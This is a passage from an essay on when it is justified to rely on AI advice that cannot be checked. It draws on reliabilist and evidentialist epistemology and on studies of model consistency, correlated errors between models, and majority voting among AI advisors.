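In case 3, following the system gives eight more correct choices per 100, so according to decision theory, the user should follow it. The reliabilist objects only to a firm belief that A is better, because a reliable process must be right much more than half the time (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Reliabilist Epistemology*, 2008). Some reliabilists instead call a level of confidence justified if a well-calibrated process produced it. Goldman objected that someone whose opinions happen to be right 70% of the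 time could be perfectly calibrated by holding each with 70% confidence, without a good reason for any of them. The philosopher Weng Hong Tang therefore requires a person's confidence to match the objective chance of being right, given the grounds they have. In case 3 that chance is about 60%, so Tang's reliabilist and the evidentialist agree.

Under four of the standards, the doctor in case 4 also shouldn't adopt the answer. The fact outweighs the recommendation for the evidentialist and the decision theorist, it is a defeater for the reliabilist, and it meets Lange's condition for withholding deference. The sceptic gave the recommendation no weight to begin with. Only a strict defender of preemption would tell her to set the fact aside.

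### Reliable without knowing it

Case 1 resembles one of the oldest objections to reliabilism. In 1980, the philosopher Laurence BonJour imagined Norman, whose clairvoyance is perfectly reliable. Norman has no evidence for or against the existence of clairvoyance or his having it. One day he comes to believe that the President is in New York City, without any accompanying image or sensation. Reliabilism seems to imply that the belief is justified, but BonJour thinks it plainly isn't.

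Keith Lehrer's 1990 version is closer to AI. A surgeon implants a device in the head of Mr Truetemp, who doesn't know it is there. The device measures the temperature accurately and makes him think of the reading. These thoughts slightly puzzle him, but he accepts them and never checks a thermometer. When he thinks it is 104 degrees, he is right, but Lehrer says he doesn't know it.

Goldman shares the intuition but explains it away. On his account, people keep a mental list of good and bad ways to form beliefs, and judge new cases by comparing them with the list. Clairvoyance resembles the bad ways, so Norman seems unjustified even though he is reliable. Nagel (2012), in *Knowledge and Reliability*, replies that this explains Truetemp less well. A process that is merely missing from the list should leave people undecided, yet many feel sure that Truetemp lacks knowledge. *Reliabilism, truetemp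 and new perceptual faculties* argues that people react this way because the story has too little detail to show what Truetemp's situation would be like.

Nagel's own reply is more useful for AI. Truetemp forms his belief in two stages, first receiving a thought from the device and then accepting it. Accepting any odd thought that comes to mind is unreliable, even if this device happens to supply only true ones.

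Suppose the ward's computer has ten unlabelled programs, of which one is 90% accurate and nine are no better than a coin toss. A doctor who opened one at random and believed it would be right 54% of the time ((90 + 9 × 50) ÷ 10). In case 1 she has opened the good one, but her method is poor. A reliabilist who counts the choice of program as part of the process can therefore agree with the evidentialist. Whether to count that choice is another instance of the generality problem.

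Reliabilists can also appeal to defeaters. Goldman's 1979 theory says that a belief from a reliable process is justified only if the person has no other available reliable process that, if also used, would have led them not to hold it. He later suggested that Norman's belief has a defeater, presumably because Norman would drop the belief if he thought about where it came from. The doctor in case 1 could do the same. But the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that Goldman's definition has trouble when one defeater cancels another, as when a friend says that a red-looking vase is really white and then admits to joking. *Norman and Truetemp Revisited Reliabilistically* (2016) rejects several existing replies and looks for the defeater in the mechanisms by which people monitor their own beliefs.

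When nobody can check a system's advice, it matters whether users need a reason to trust it or only need to lack reasons for doubt. Users can easily lack reasons for doubt, since a system that is wrong about half its patients may never attract a complaint. Requiring a reason for trust is a better safeguard, but a reliabilist who requires one has given up the claim that reliability is enough to make reliance appropriate.

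### Good evidence for an unreliable system

Case 2 raises the opposite difficulty, which Lehrer and Stewart Cohen introduced in 1983 as the new evil demon problem. In this problem, someone has had exactly your experiences and reasons exactly as you do, but a demon produces all of the experiences. This person's beliefs about their surroundings are false, while yours are mostly true. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The New Evil Demon Problem* sets out the argument with two premises, that the demon's victim is no less justified than you are and that the processes behind the victim's beliefs are wholly unreliable. It follows that a belief can be justified without a reliable process.

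In a less fanciful version, two doctors read identical trial reports about two different systems. One developer collected its data honestly and the other made its data up. The doctors have the same evidence and reason equally well, so it seems odd to say that only one of them was justified in believing her system.

Some reliabilists accept this consequence and say that the second doctor's belief was unjustified but blameless. People can break a rule without being at fault, for instance when they couldn't have known the facts that made their action wrong. In 1988, Goldman drew a similar distinction between strong justification, which requires a reliable process, and weak justification, which belongs to blameless beliefs from unreliable processes. BonJour answered that this misses the intuition that the victim is at least as justified as we are.

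Blamelessness also covers too many cases. A third doctor who had been hypnotised into trusting the system would be blameless too, but the doctor who read the trials has much better grounds for her belief. The philosopher Robert Audi made this point about brainwashing.

Case 2 is also less extreme than the demon's world, because most trials are honest. Suppose that among 100 systems with evidence this good, 95 are 90% accurate and five are 40% accurate. A doctor who trusts all of them will be right 87.5% of the time. If the process behind her belief is "trusting systems with evidence like this", it is reliable, and a reliabilist can say her belief was justified even though this system is worse than a coin toss.

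So reliabilists who count how a doctor chooses systems can agree with the evidentialist about cases 1 and 2, while those who look only at the system disagree with the evidentialist about both. One reason to look at the system comes from the philosopher Sanford Goldberg, who argues that when people believe what they are told, their justification depends partly on how reliably the speaker formed the belief. By the same reasoning, a doctor's careful choice can't make up for an inaccurate system.

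Goldman (2011) suggested combining the two theories. In a simple version of his proposal, a belief is justified only if the person's total evidence supports it and a reliable process produced it. If the process is just the system, the doctor in case 1 fails the first condition and the doctor in case 2 fails the second. This is a sensible account of what people want, but when correctness is hidden, a doctor who meets both conditions can't tell whether she is in the same position as the doctor in case 2.

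### Is computational reliabilism purely externalist?

Externalists hold that whether a belief is justified can depend on facts the believer has no access to. Durán presents computational reliabilism as an externalist theory, and his definition is consistent with that, since it requires a reliable algorithm but doesn't mention the user's reasons. By that definition, the doctor in case 1 is justified.

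But Durán mostly uses "external" to mean external to the algorithm, in contrast with transparency. His reliability indicators, such as validation studies and expert debates, are outside the program, but he calls them accessible practices. Schmidt and Blatt describe the theory as a hybrid because Durán and Formanek also expect people to give explicit reasons for thinking a process is reliable. That demand makes sense only if the theory is meant to guide people who can't directly see which systems are reliable.

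A defender of the externalist reading can reply that even if people can inspect the indicators, not every believer has to. Durán compares the indicators to what makes a microscope reliable, including the laws of optics behind its design and a scientific community able to accept or reject what observers report. A first-year student can presumably learn from a microscope without knowing any optics. Durán also admits that human limits put some indicators out of reach, which would be a serious problem if every user had to check them.

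The definition is best read as externalist about the individual user, meaning that a user's reliance can be appropriate even if they have no reason to think the system reliable. The practical advice is best read differently, and it is the only part a user can apply, since "believe reliable systems" is no easier to follow in case 2 than "follow correct advice".

### Four questions in one word

Calling someone's reliance appropriate may mean that their belief was justified, that their decision was rational, that they were blameless, or that their policy was good. The standards apply to different questions, so they conflict less than they seem to.

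Whether a decision is rational depends on what the doctor had reason to expect. The doctor was rational to decide alone in case 1, to follow the system in cases 2 and 3, and to override it in case 4. A reliabilist can accept this, since reliabilism is a theory of belief and not of choice.

Whether a policy is good depends on its results. In case 1, always following the system would give 30 more correct choices per 100 than deciding alone, and in case 2 it would give 20 fewer. In case 4, if the doctor overrode the system whenever she knew such a fact about a patient, she would be right for 69% of those patients instead of 31%. An evidentialist can accept these figures too.

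Blame depends on how much care someone took, given what they could have done. The doctor in case 2 did nothing wrong. If the doctor in case 1 had followed the program without asking who made it, she would have been careless, even though her patients would have benefited. *On Mr Truetemp's Lack of Virtue* argues that Truetemp shows no curiosity about his strange thoughts but isn't to blame, because the surgery made him incurious. The doctor in case 1 would have no such excuse, unless an emergency left her no time to ask.

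So everyone can agree that the doctor in case 2 made a rational decision and was blameless, but was following a bad policy. They can still disagree about whether her belief was justified. The philosopher Kent Bach would say that she was justified in believing it, although the belief itself was not justified. His critics reply that if she was justified in believing it, then the belief was justified too. The answer may matter to a theory of knowledge, but it is hard to see how it would change what the doctor should do.

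Two other disagreements are about what it is rational to do, so separating the four questions doesn't resolve them. The sceptic and the evidentialist would advise the doctor in case 2 differently, because they disagree about how far evidence can support advice that nobody can check. In case 1, where she has no evidence, some decision theorists would let her choose any coherent prior, and others would have her use a cautious rule such as maxmin.

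### When an institution holds the evidence

A doctor who can't examine an AI system may still be able to rely on certifiers, as Schmidt and Blatt recommend. They propose that developers give certifiers a "construction model" that lists the system's main components and design choices, the problems the developers expect in particular uses, and what they have done about them. Certifiers could also run something like a clinical trial. Schmidt and Blatt add that the reasons for calling a system reliable should be more detailed when the stakes are higher. They think trust in certifiers is unlikely to be reasonable unless outsiders are free to expose misconduct by certifiers.

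A certifier's approval can make deferring the right choice in case 1. Suppose again that one program in ten is 90% accurate and the others are right half the time. A hospital committee approves 90% of the good programs and 10% of the others. Out of 100 programs, it would be expected to approve 9 good ones and 9 others, so an approved program has an even chance of being good and an expected accuracy of 70%. A doctor who is right 60% of the time should defer to it, even if the approval is all she knows about it.

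If the committee can't tell good programs from bad and approves half of each, an approved program still has an expected accuracy of 54%, and she should decide alone. She sees the same approval whether or not the committee can tell the difference, so she needs some reason to think it can, though she doesn't need to see its evidence.

A committee could get evidence that the system is reliable in choosing between treatments by organising a randomised trial of its recommendations, which no single doctor could run. For the archive, it could plant trends and check whether the system finds them. For a contested court case, it might have only its members' opinions. A careless committee can also recreate case 2 for everyone who relies on it. On Goldberg's view, their beliefs would be less justified because of a mistake they had no part in.

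An institution can also rely on evidence that nobody there remembers. In one of Goldman's examples, Sally reads in a good newspaper that broccoli is healthy, and a year later she still believes it but has forgotten the article. Goldman thinks her belief is still justified, because she had good evidence when she formed it. Hospital staff might rely on a system in the same way after everyone who examined it has left. But unlike broccoli, an AI system can change overnight when its developer updates it, and the old examination supports trust in the new version only if the update did not make it less accurate.

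## What one system's consistency shows about its correctness

A committee that can't run a trial or plant trends in an archive can still ask a system more questions and check whether its answers are consistent. Suppose it asks 50 times whether treatment A or B is better for a patient, and the system picks A 45 times. The system's self-consistency, the share of repeated answers that match the most common one, is then 90%. The committee could also ask about three treatments and find that the system ranks A above B, B above C, and C above A. These answers fail a logical consistency check because they can't all be true, whatever would have happened to the patient.

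A system can give the same answer whenever a question is repeated and still contradict itself on related questions, which repetition alone would not reveal. In *Dutch Books for Language Models*, Andrews and Sarkar (2026) asked 15 models for probabilities about stock returns, putting each question in a separate session. One model, GPT-OSS-120B, gave the same answer all five times to 95% of the questions, yet its answers to related questions often clashed. In an especially bad case, the stated probabilities were 40% that a return would fall in one range, 38% that it would fall in the next, and 82%, rather than 78%, that it would fall in either.

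### Proving an error without an answer key

Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023), in *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, set out the general form of a logical check:

If P(*x*₁, …, *x*ₙ), then Q(*y*₁, …, *y*ₙ)

Here the *x*s are questions and the *y*s are their true answers, which may be unknown. P is a relation between the questions, and people can verify whether it holds. If it does, the relation Q must hold between the true answers. If the system's own answers break Q, at least one of them is wrong. For example, a forecaster who gives Argentina a 50% chance of winning the World Cup must give it at least a 50% chance of surviving the group stage. If the second figure is lower, we know before any match is played that at least one forecast is wrong, but not which one. Even the sceptic can accept this evidence, since it requires only logic and an understanding of the questions.

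Fluri and colleagues tested the idea on Leela Chess Zero, a chess engine far stronger than any human, so no person could reliably check its assessments of individual positions. Leela scores a position from −1 for a loss to 1 for a win. Rotating or mirroring a board doesn't change who should win if there are no pawns and castling is impossible. Yet across 200,000 such positions, Leela's scores for different orientations of the same board differed by more than 0.05 in 20.2% of cases and by more than 0.25 in 0.6%. Having Leela search eight times as many continuations reduced the number of inconsistencies by a factor of only 3 to 6.6. An algorithm that deliberately looked for inconsistencies found up to nine times as many large ones as random sampling did, so a low failure rate on random questions can be misleading.

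Leela made these errors and still played better than any human. A failed check proves a system is fallible but doesn't show that its user would do better alone. The failure matters more when it bears on the decision at hand. In another of the 2023 experiments, GPT-3.5-turbo decided whether to grant bail to 1,560 suspects. In 78 cases, it refused bail but granted it when the researchers made the suspect's criminal record worse. A judge could see that something was wrong with those decisions without knowing which suspects would have come to court.

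### Why passing is weaker evidence

Suppose A is better than B, and B better than C. A system that ranks them C, B, A is wrong about every pair, but its answers are consistent with each other.

Passing a check can still make it more likely that the answers are true. If correct answers always pass, then:

Odds that all the answers are right after a pass = odds before × 1/*w*

Here *w* is the probability that a set of answers with at least one error would pass the consistency check. Comparing three treatments in pairs takes three comparisons, which have eight possible sets of answers. One set is completely right, and five of the other seven are consistent. If those seven are equally likely, *w* is 5/7, and a pass multiplies the odds that all three answers are right by 1.4. A committee that began with 50% confidence that all three were right should raise it to 58% after a pass and lower it to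 zero after a failure.

Harder checks are more informative. With four treatments there are six comparisons and 64 possible sets of answers, only 24 of which are consistent. A pass would then raise the committee's confidence from 50% to 73%. With ten treatments, a system that made scattered mistakes would almost never pass.

But mistakes aren't always scattered. A system that ranked treatments by how recently regulators had approved them would pass every time, however many treatments it compared. Suppose the committee starts with a 50% probability that the answers are right, 25% that they contain scattered errors, and 25% that they follow a mistaken rule like this one. A long series of passes would practically rule out scattered errors and raise the probability that the answers are right to 67%. More passes could not raise it further, because correct answers and answers that follow the mistaken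 rule both always pass. In this respect the committee is like Roxanne, who checked her petrol gauge against its own readings.

Philosophers have studied when the coherence of several reports makes them more likely to be true. Suppose ten people are equally likely to have committed a crime, and two witnesses name the same one. If the witnesses have never met, and each names the culprit 30% of the time and otherwise picks one of the other nine at random, the person they both name has a 62% probability of being guilty. If both witnesses are guessing, the probability stays at 10%. If the second copies the first, it is 30%, the same as with the first witness alone. The philosopher Erik Olsson has argued that coherence supports truth only when the reports are independent and each has some credibility of its own, as in the first case.

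Even under those conditions, the more coherent of two sets of reports isn't always the more probable, other things being equal. Olsson, and separately Luc Bovens and Stephan Hartmann, proved that this is true for every measure of coherence. In Bovens and Hartmann's proof, one set can be more probable than the other when the sources are very reliable, but less probable when they are not. One AI system's answers to related questions don't fit the favourable conditions well anyway, because they all come from the same model and may share a mistaken assumption.

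### Are more consistent systems more accurate?

Researchers can find out how often inaccurate systems pass by using questions whose answers are known. Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024), in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, ran ten checks on forecasters built from the language models of the time. One of the most informative was based on a rule of probability:

Pr(A) × Pr(B | A) = Pr(A and B)

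Forecasters that broke this rule more badly also made less accurate forecasts, with a correlation of 0.92 on one set of questions and 0.71 on another. The simpler requirement that the probabilities of an event and its opposite add up to 100% was a much less dependable guide to accuracy. Violations of it had correlations of 0.60 and −0.36 with forecasting error, so on the second set the forecasters that broke it more tended to be slightly more accurate. A forecaster that answers 50% to every question passes this check and several others.

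Andrews and Sarkar combined all the logical relations among their questions into one measure. They treated a model's probabilities as betting odds and calculated the profit someone could guarantee by betting against it, whatever happened to the stocks. A set of bets that guarantees a profit is called a Dutch book, and coherent probabilities never allow one. The guaranteed profit ranged from about 0.2 cents per dollar staked for the most coherent model to 20 cents for the least. Ranking the models by coherence gave nearly the same order as ranking them by accuracy (a correlation of 0.91), though several models may have seen the outcomes in training. But Andrews and Sarkar point out that someone who was certain every stock would rise by exactly 150% would be perfectly coherent, so coherence doesn't guarantee accuracy.

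In one study, asking GPT-OSS-120B all 14 questions about a stock in one prompt removed nearly all its incoherence. A user who asks related questions in a single conversation may therefore learn only that the system can make its answers match. Asking the questions in separate sessions is a better test of consistency.

How consistent a model appears also depends on the check. *LLM-as-a-Prophet* (2025) reports that most of the models it tested did very well on two simple checks, so those checks hardly distinguish between models. In *OptimismBench* (2026), five models gave two events together a higher probability than one of them alone on only 0% to 10% of items. But on 27% to 47% of items, their probabilities failed to move steadily in the right direction as the evidence became stronger.

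Correlations across models help an organisation choose a system, but a user who already has one needs to know which answers to doubt. *Latent Coherence* (Potash, 2026) tested whether a model's consistency can show this, using seven recent models and problems with exact answers. In one kind of problem, a model reads reports about a claim from sources with known track records and estimates the probability that the claim is true. In separate sessions, it estimates the probability that a source is careful, and how likely the claim would be if the source were careful or careless. These estimates imply a second probability for the claim, which should equal the first.

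In all seven models, bigger gaps between the two probabilities went with bigger errors in the direct answer, with correlations of 0.40 to 0.62. Part of this relationship is guaranteed, because if two estimates are far apart, at least one must be far from the truth. A small gap doesn't guarantee a small error. Potash measured gaps in log-odds, where 0.1 is about 2.5 percentage points for probabilities near 50%. The most coherent model, GPT-6.1 Sol, had an average gap of 0.08, but its direct answers were 0.34 from the truth on average.

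### Which answer should change?

*Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts* (Yuan, Alur and colleagues, 2026) explains why it is difficult to correct an inconsistency. Suppose a system gives a candidate a 40% chance of winning by at least 1% of the vote and a 50% chance of winning by at least 5%. Changing both figures to 45% would remove the contradiction. If the true probabilities were 50% and 40%, both forecasts would improve. If they were 40% and 30%, the first forecast was already right and the change would make it wrong.

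When a system gives two conflicting answers, no general rule identifies the faulty one. In Potash's experiment, when Gemini 3.8 Flash's two estimates were far apart, the one built up from smaller questions was closer to the truth 64% of the time. For Claude Haiku 5.5 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, the direct estimate was usually closer. Users can't tell which kind of system they have without testing it on some questions whose answers they know.

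The reasoning behind inconsistent forecasts can help correct them. Yuan and colleagues trained a small model to revise a forecaster's answers to related questions after reading the answers and the reasoning behind them. The revised forecasts were 9.3% more accurate on a standard measure of forecasting error, and 82% to 90% of the inconsistency was gone. Without the reasoning, accuracy improved by only 2.7%. When a language model without special training reconciled the forecasts, they became fully consistent but about 4% less accurate.

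The successful method learned from past forecasts whose outcomes were known, so it isn't clear how well it would work on questions whose outcomes are never known. Training a system to be consistent also makes later consistency checks less informative, because its wrong answers become more likely to pass. If *w* rose from 50% to 90%, a pass would multiply the odds that the answers were right by 1.1 instead of 2.

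### Asking the same question again

Repeating a question is easier than designing a logical check, and many developers treat a model's self-consistency as a measure of confidence. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) examined this practice using 265,000 answers from three sizes of GPT-4.1. Fifty-three people on a graduate course had collected the answers by asking each question 50 times. Some questions came from GPQA, a set of graduate-level multiple-choice questions with four options, and others from a mathematics competition. Self-consistency correlated positively with whether the most common answer was correct, but the correlations were only 0.20 to 0.59.

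The largest model, GPT-4.1, was the most consistent on GPQA and one of the hardest to judge by its consistency. On 77% of questions, at least 80% of its answers agreed, and on 48% of those questions the most common answer was wrong. Ding's figures imply that it reached this level of agreement on about 83% of the questions it got right and 71% of those it got wrong. High agreement therefore multiplied the odds that it was right by only 83/71, or 1.17, which raised the probability from 48% to 52%. When the mid-sized model was asked to reason step by step, the same level of agreement raised the probability from 58% to 72%.

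GPT-4.1 dates from early 2025, and these error rates don't describe today's much stronger models. Ding also ran a small test on newer Claude models, which have since been overtaken too. When at least 80% of a model's answers agreed, Claude Opus 4.7 was wrong 36% of the time and Claude Sonnet 4.6 20% of the time. GPT-4.1 had made some of the same errors, and a few may be mistakes in the answer key.

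A model can repeat a wrong answer because the same flaw affects every attempt. On 28% of the GPQA questions, GPT-4.1 was consistently wrong for every participant who asked, even though they wrote their own prompts. Some of its consistency also depended little on the content of the answers. When Ding shuffled the four options on 48 questions, the model's most common answer had the same content in every order for only 56% of them. Shuffling is a logical check because the correct answer doesn't depend on its letter, and it revealed errors that 50 repetitions had not.

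Rewording a question works in a similar way. *Revealing what benchmark scores hide* (2026) tested 21 models on school mathematics problems. The median model got at least one rewording wrong for 18% of the problems it solved in their usual wording. Rewording can also show whether averaging several answers would help. Potash asked some questions in three ways and found that much of GLM 5.3's inconsistency varied with the wording, so averaging would reduce it. More of Gemini 3.8 Flash's inconsistency seemed to persist whatever the wording.

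The best current models are still inconsistent on some easy questions. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that most people can answer, such as how many mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The five best models were right 96% to 98% of the time on a single try. When they had to be right across repeated tries and close variants of a question, their average score fell to 86%. Some drop is unavoidable, since a system that is right 97% of the time and errs at random will get four questions in a row right only 89% of the time. The test also consists of questions that at least one leading model had already got wrong, so the scores don't show how often models fail on easy questions in general.

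All five models answered at least one version of every question correctly, so repeating or rewording a question would usually have exposed a mistake. It would rarely have done so on the GPQA questions where GPT-4.1 gave the same wrong answer almost every time. A doctor who asks a system about A and B can't tell which kind of question she has asked. To work out how much 90% agreement should raise her confidence, she needs to know how often the system is that consistent when it is wrong. Ding could calculate this because GPQA has an answer key, but the doctor has to assume that a figure from checkable questions also holds for hers.

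## What agreement between AI systems shows

A doctor who suspects that a system is repeating a mistake could ask a different system. If one built by another company also recommends treatment A, that seems better evidence than the first system recommending A fifty times. How much better depends on how often the two systems make the same mistakes.

### Why agreement can be evidence

The classic argument for trusting agreement is a theorem that the Marquis de Condorcet published in 1785. *Bridging Dependence* (2026) sets out its assumptions. Voters choose between two options, one of which is correct. They are equally accurate, each is right more than half the time, and they vote independently. The majority of an odd number of voters then becomes more accurate as the number grows, approaching 100%. If each voter is right 80% of the time, a majority vote among three is right 90% of the time, and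 among nine, 98%. If each voter is right less than half the time, adding voters makes the majority less accurate. When each is right 40% of the time, a majority vote among three is right 35% of the time.

Agreement is stronger evidence when a question has many possible wrong answers, because independent systems will rarely choose the same one. Suppose two systems are each 80% accurate on questions with four options, and their errors are independent and spread evenly over the wrong options. Both are right on 64% of questions and both are wrong on 4%, but they choose the same wrong option on only a third of that 4%, or 1.3% of all questions. An answer they agree on is therefore right 98% of the time (64 ÷ 65.3). With only two options, such as treatments A and B, two wrong answers always match, so an answer they agree on is right 94% of the time (64 ÷ 68).

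Now suppose the systems are both wrong on 15% of the four-option questions and pick the same wrong option on 87% of those, so they agree on a wrong answer on 13% of all questions. Each is still 80% accurate, so both are right on 75%. An agreed answer is therefore right 85% of the time (75 ÷ 88), which is little better than the 80% the doctor would get from one system alone.

Goldman's test for a second expert explains the difference. A second system's agreement multiplies the odds that an answer is right by a ratio, which is the probability that the second system would give that answer if the answer were right, divided by the probability that it would give it if the answer were wrong. The odds start at 4 to 1. With independent errors, the ratio is 12 and agreement raises the odds to 48 to 1. With shared errors, the ratio is 1.4 and the odds stay below 6 to 1. Without an answer key, the doctor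 sees only how often the systems agree, which is on 65% of questions in the first case and 88% in the second. Agreement is weaker evidence in the second case, even though the higher rate looks more reassuring. She can't treat a high rate as a warning either, because more accurate systems also agree more often.

### How often AI systems share mistakes

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) examines questions that two models both answered wrongly. On one leaderboard, with 71 models and four options per question, the two gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had chosen among the wrong options at random. On another, with 349 models and up to ten options, the figures were 42% and 13%. Models from the same company matched more often, and so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies. A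 model from Google and one from the company Writer matched on 99.9% of the questions both got wrong, although the researchers knew of no public connection between the two.

Kim and colleagues used one model's answers as the answer key for grading others. This overstated the accuracy of models less accurate than the one that supplied the key, because mistakes they shared with it counted as correct.

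Matching errors don't prove that two models have the same flaw, because some wrong options are more tempting than others. If one wrong option attracted three-quarters of the wrong answers and the other two split the rest, two models that erred independently would still match 59% of the time. This matters to researchers who want to know why models fail alike, but not much to the doctor, because a tempting wrong answer weakens the evidence from agreement whatever makes it tempting.

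Ding compared GPT-4.1 with three Claude models, made by a different company, on 46 of the graduate-level questions. GPT-4.1 and Claude Haiku 4.5 missed 15 of the same questions and chose the same wrong option on 10 of them. GPT-4.1 made the same wrong choice as Claude Sonnet 4.6 on 10 of 14 shared misses, and as Claude Opus 4.7 on 6 of 12. Allowing for each model's preference for particular answer letters, chance would have produced matches on 27% to 38% of the shared misses. The samples are small, and the Opus result could easily be luck.

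More recent models show the same pattern. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, had GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 judge which of two AI responses was better. On 400 comparisons, the three judges were right 91% to 93% of the time, but they made the same error 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. At that rate, two judges that are each wrong on 8% of comparisons would both be wrong on about 4.9%, instead of 0.6%. When they agreed, they would be right about 95% of the time, compared with 99% if they were independent. By Goldman's test, the second judge's agreement multiplies the odds that the first is right by 1.6, while agreement from an independent judge of the same accuracy would multiply them by 11.5.

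### What a panel's vote is worth

Researchers often summarise shared errors as an effective number of independent voters:

Effective number = *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1) × ρ)

Here *n* is the number of systems and ρ is the average correlation between their errors. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) asked nine models from seven families how pairs of sentences were logically related. ρ was 0.39, so the nine models were worth about 2.2 independent ones. At that correlation, no number of models could be worth more than 2.6.

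All nine models gave the same answer to 319 of 1,000 questions, and that answer was right 91% of the time, where "right" means matching the most common answer among 100 people. If equally accurate models had made independent errors, their unanimous answers would have been right 99.99% of the time. Unanimous answers were still more reliable than the rest, as the majority answer was right on only 63% of the questions where at least one model disagreed.

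Some questions are harder for everyone, so even independent voters tend to make errors on the same questions. Kohli estimated that difficulty explained only 7% to 14% of the panel's shortfall. But Kohli measured difficulty by how much people disagreed, and human judgements of difficulty are a poor guide to what is hard for models. The true share may therefore be larger.

Shared errors can make a majority vote less accurate than the best single model. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models on 305 four-option questions. On questions that models got wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average, the figure used in the two-system example. A majority vote of all 15 was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, was right on 90.5%. At least one model had the right answer on 98.4%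 of questions, but it was often outvoted.

Majority voting can help someone who doesn't know which AI model is best. The 15 models in the study by Manrique and colleagues averaged about 75% accuracy, and only four of them beat the vote. Someone who would otherwise have picked a model at random gains almost ten percentage points by polling all of them, though someone who knows that recent flagship models tend to do better might gain as much by picking one of those. Manrique and colleagues conclude that majority voting doesn't help, which is true for someone who knows which model is best, but identifying that model requires an answer key. The vote falls well short of the 98% that 15 independent voters of 75% accuracy would reach.

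### Dissent and unanimity

Even accurate independent advisors often disagree, though users may take their disagreement as a bad sign. *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers* (Sasahara, Naito and Fujie, 2026) calculates that if 20 independent advisors are each 90% accurate on yes-or-no questions, the majority is almost always right, yet at least two advisors dissent 61% of the time.

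If advisors are independent and equally accurate, and both answers start out equally likely, the majority's chance of being right depends only on the advisors' accuracy and the margin of the vote. When each advisor is right 70% of the time, an 8–6 majority has an 84.5% chance of being right, the same as two advisors who agree.

Unanimity can even be weaker evidence than a split. Suppose ten systems answer yes-or-no questions. On 5% of questions a shared flaw makes all ten give the same wrong answer, and on the rest each is independently right 80% of the time. All ten will be right on about 10% of questions and wrong on about 5%, so a unanimous answer is right only 67% of the time. An 8–2 vote rules out the shared flaw, and the majority is then right more than 99.9% of the time. Sasahara and colleagues relate this effect, known as the paradox of unanimity, to panels of AI advisors. To know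 when to worry, the doctor would need some idea of how common the shared flaw is, which she can't get from the votes alone.

### Finding more independent advisors

Choosing AI systems from different companies does little to make their opinions independent. In Kohli's panel, the three pairs of models with the most similar errors all came from different companies. Keeping only the best model from each family lowered the effective number of voters to 1.9, apparently because the best models fail on the same hard questions.

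Adding weak models to a group of strong ones makes the votes more independent, but a few strong models can still be more accurate. Hossain and colleagues found an average error correlation of only 0.07 between leading models and small open-weight ones, whose parameters anyone can download. Adding five small models to six leading ones doubled the effective number of voters, from 1.9 to 3.8, and raised the accuracy of the majority vote from 90.0% to 91.5%. A majority vote of only GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 was 93.3% accurate, with an effective number of 1.4. A small model's vote is more independent mainly because it makes many mistakes that the leading models don't.

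Independence can also be estimated without an answer key. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, collected 38 models' responses to 100 open-ended prompts and compressed them in pairs, because texts that share patterns take up less space when compressed together. They adjusted for how often each character appeared, then checked the models' errors on ten separate benchmarks. The pairs whose writing had the least in common showed about half as much excess agreement on wrong answers as the pairs whose writing had the most in common.

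This could help a hospital choose a second system. But the relationship is fairly weak, and even the least similar pairs shared more errors than chance would produce. The errors were also measured on benchmarks with answer keys, so the hospital would have to assume that systems that err on different exam questions also err on different patients.

A second opinion can be more independent if it uses a different method. For the report on ten million documents, a simple program could count relevant words by year. It would miss much that a language model notices, but it would probably make different errors, so a matching trend would be stronger evidence than a second language model's agreement. Later experimenters also used different methods to improve on Wedgwood's clay pyrometer. Giving two copies of one model different halves of the archive would be less useful. Their agreement could show that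 the pattern didn't depend on a few unusual documents, but both copies might misread every document in the same way.

### Is a person's agreement better evidence?

People and AI systems tend to fail on different cases. *Can You Trust What You See?* (2026) tested people and four AI models on detecting synthetic legal evidence. Across images, one model's correctness correlated with another's at 0.66 to 0.84, but with people's at only 0.26 to 0.34. In *Human–AI collectives most accurately diagnose clinical vignettes*, individual physicians listed the correct diagnosis in 30% to 38% of the cases where a language model failed to list it.

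In *Beyond AI advice*, Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026) reanalysed more than 41,000 decisions from ten datasets on tasks such as diagnosing skin cancer and spotting deepfakes. Their data can be used to estimate how much more likely an AI's answer is to be right when a person independently reaches the same one. Their averages imply that the AI was right on 77% of cases and an unaided person on about 69%. Both were right on about 56% and both wrong on about 10%, so an answer they agreed on was right about 85% of the time. If their errors had been independent, it would have been right 88% of the time.

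By Goldman's test, the person's agreement multiplied the odds by about 1.7, out of a possible 2.2. Agreement from a second leading AI judge multiplied them by slightly less, 1.6, even though the judge was right 92% of the time and the person only 69%. The comparison is rough because the tasks were different, but it suggests that a mediocre independent opinion can provide as much evidence as an excellent one that shares the first system's mistakes.

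People's errors aren't fully independent of AI errors either. Berger and colleagues also looked at cases where the AI was wrong and one person was right, and checked what a second person had decided without seeing the AI's answer. The second person had made the same mistake as the AI 53% of the time, so some cases seem to mislead both people and AI.

A person's agreement with an AI loses much of its value if they have already seen its answer, because they may have adopted it. A hospital that wants to use agreement as evidence should therefore record the doctor's opinion before showing them the AI's. Agreement also loses value as AI systems become more accurate than people. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) reports that on most of its datasets, the AI was right and people wrong far more often than the reverse. A person who has read only a few hundred of the ten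 million documents has hardly any independent opinion about them.

### When disagreement doesn't mean error

If one system recommends treatment A and another recommends treatment B, and one treatment would have been better for the patient, then one of the systems is wrong, even if nobody ever finds out which. This assumes that the question has a single right answer, and some questions may not.

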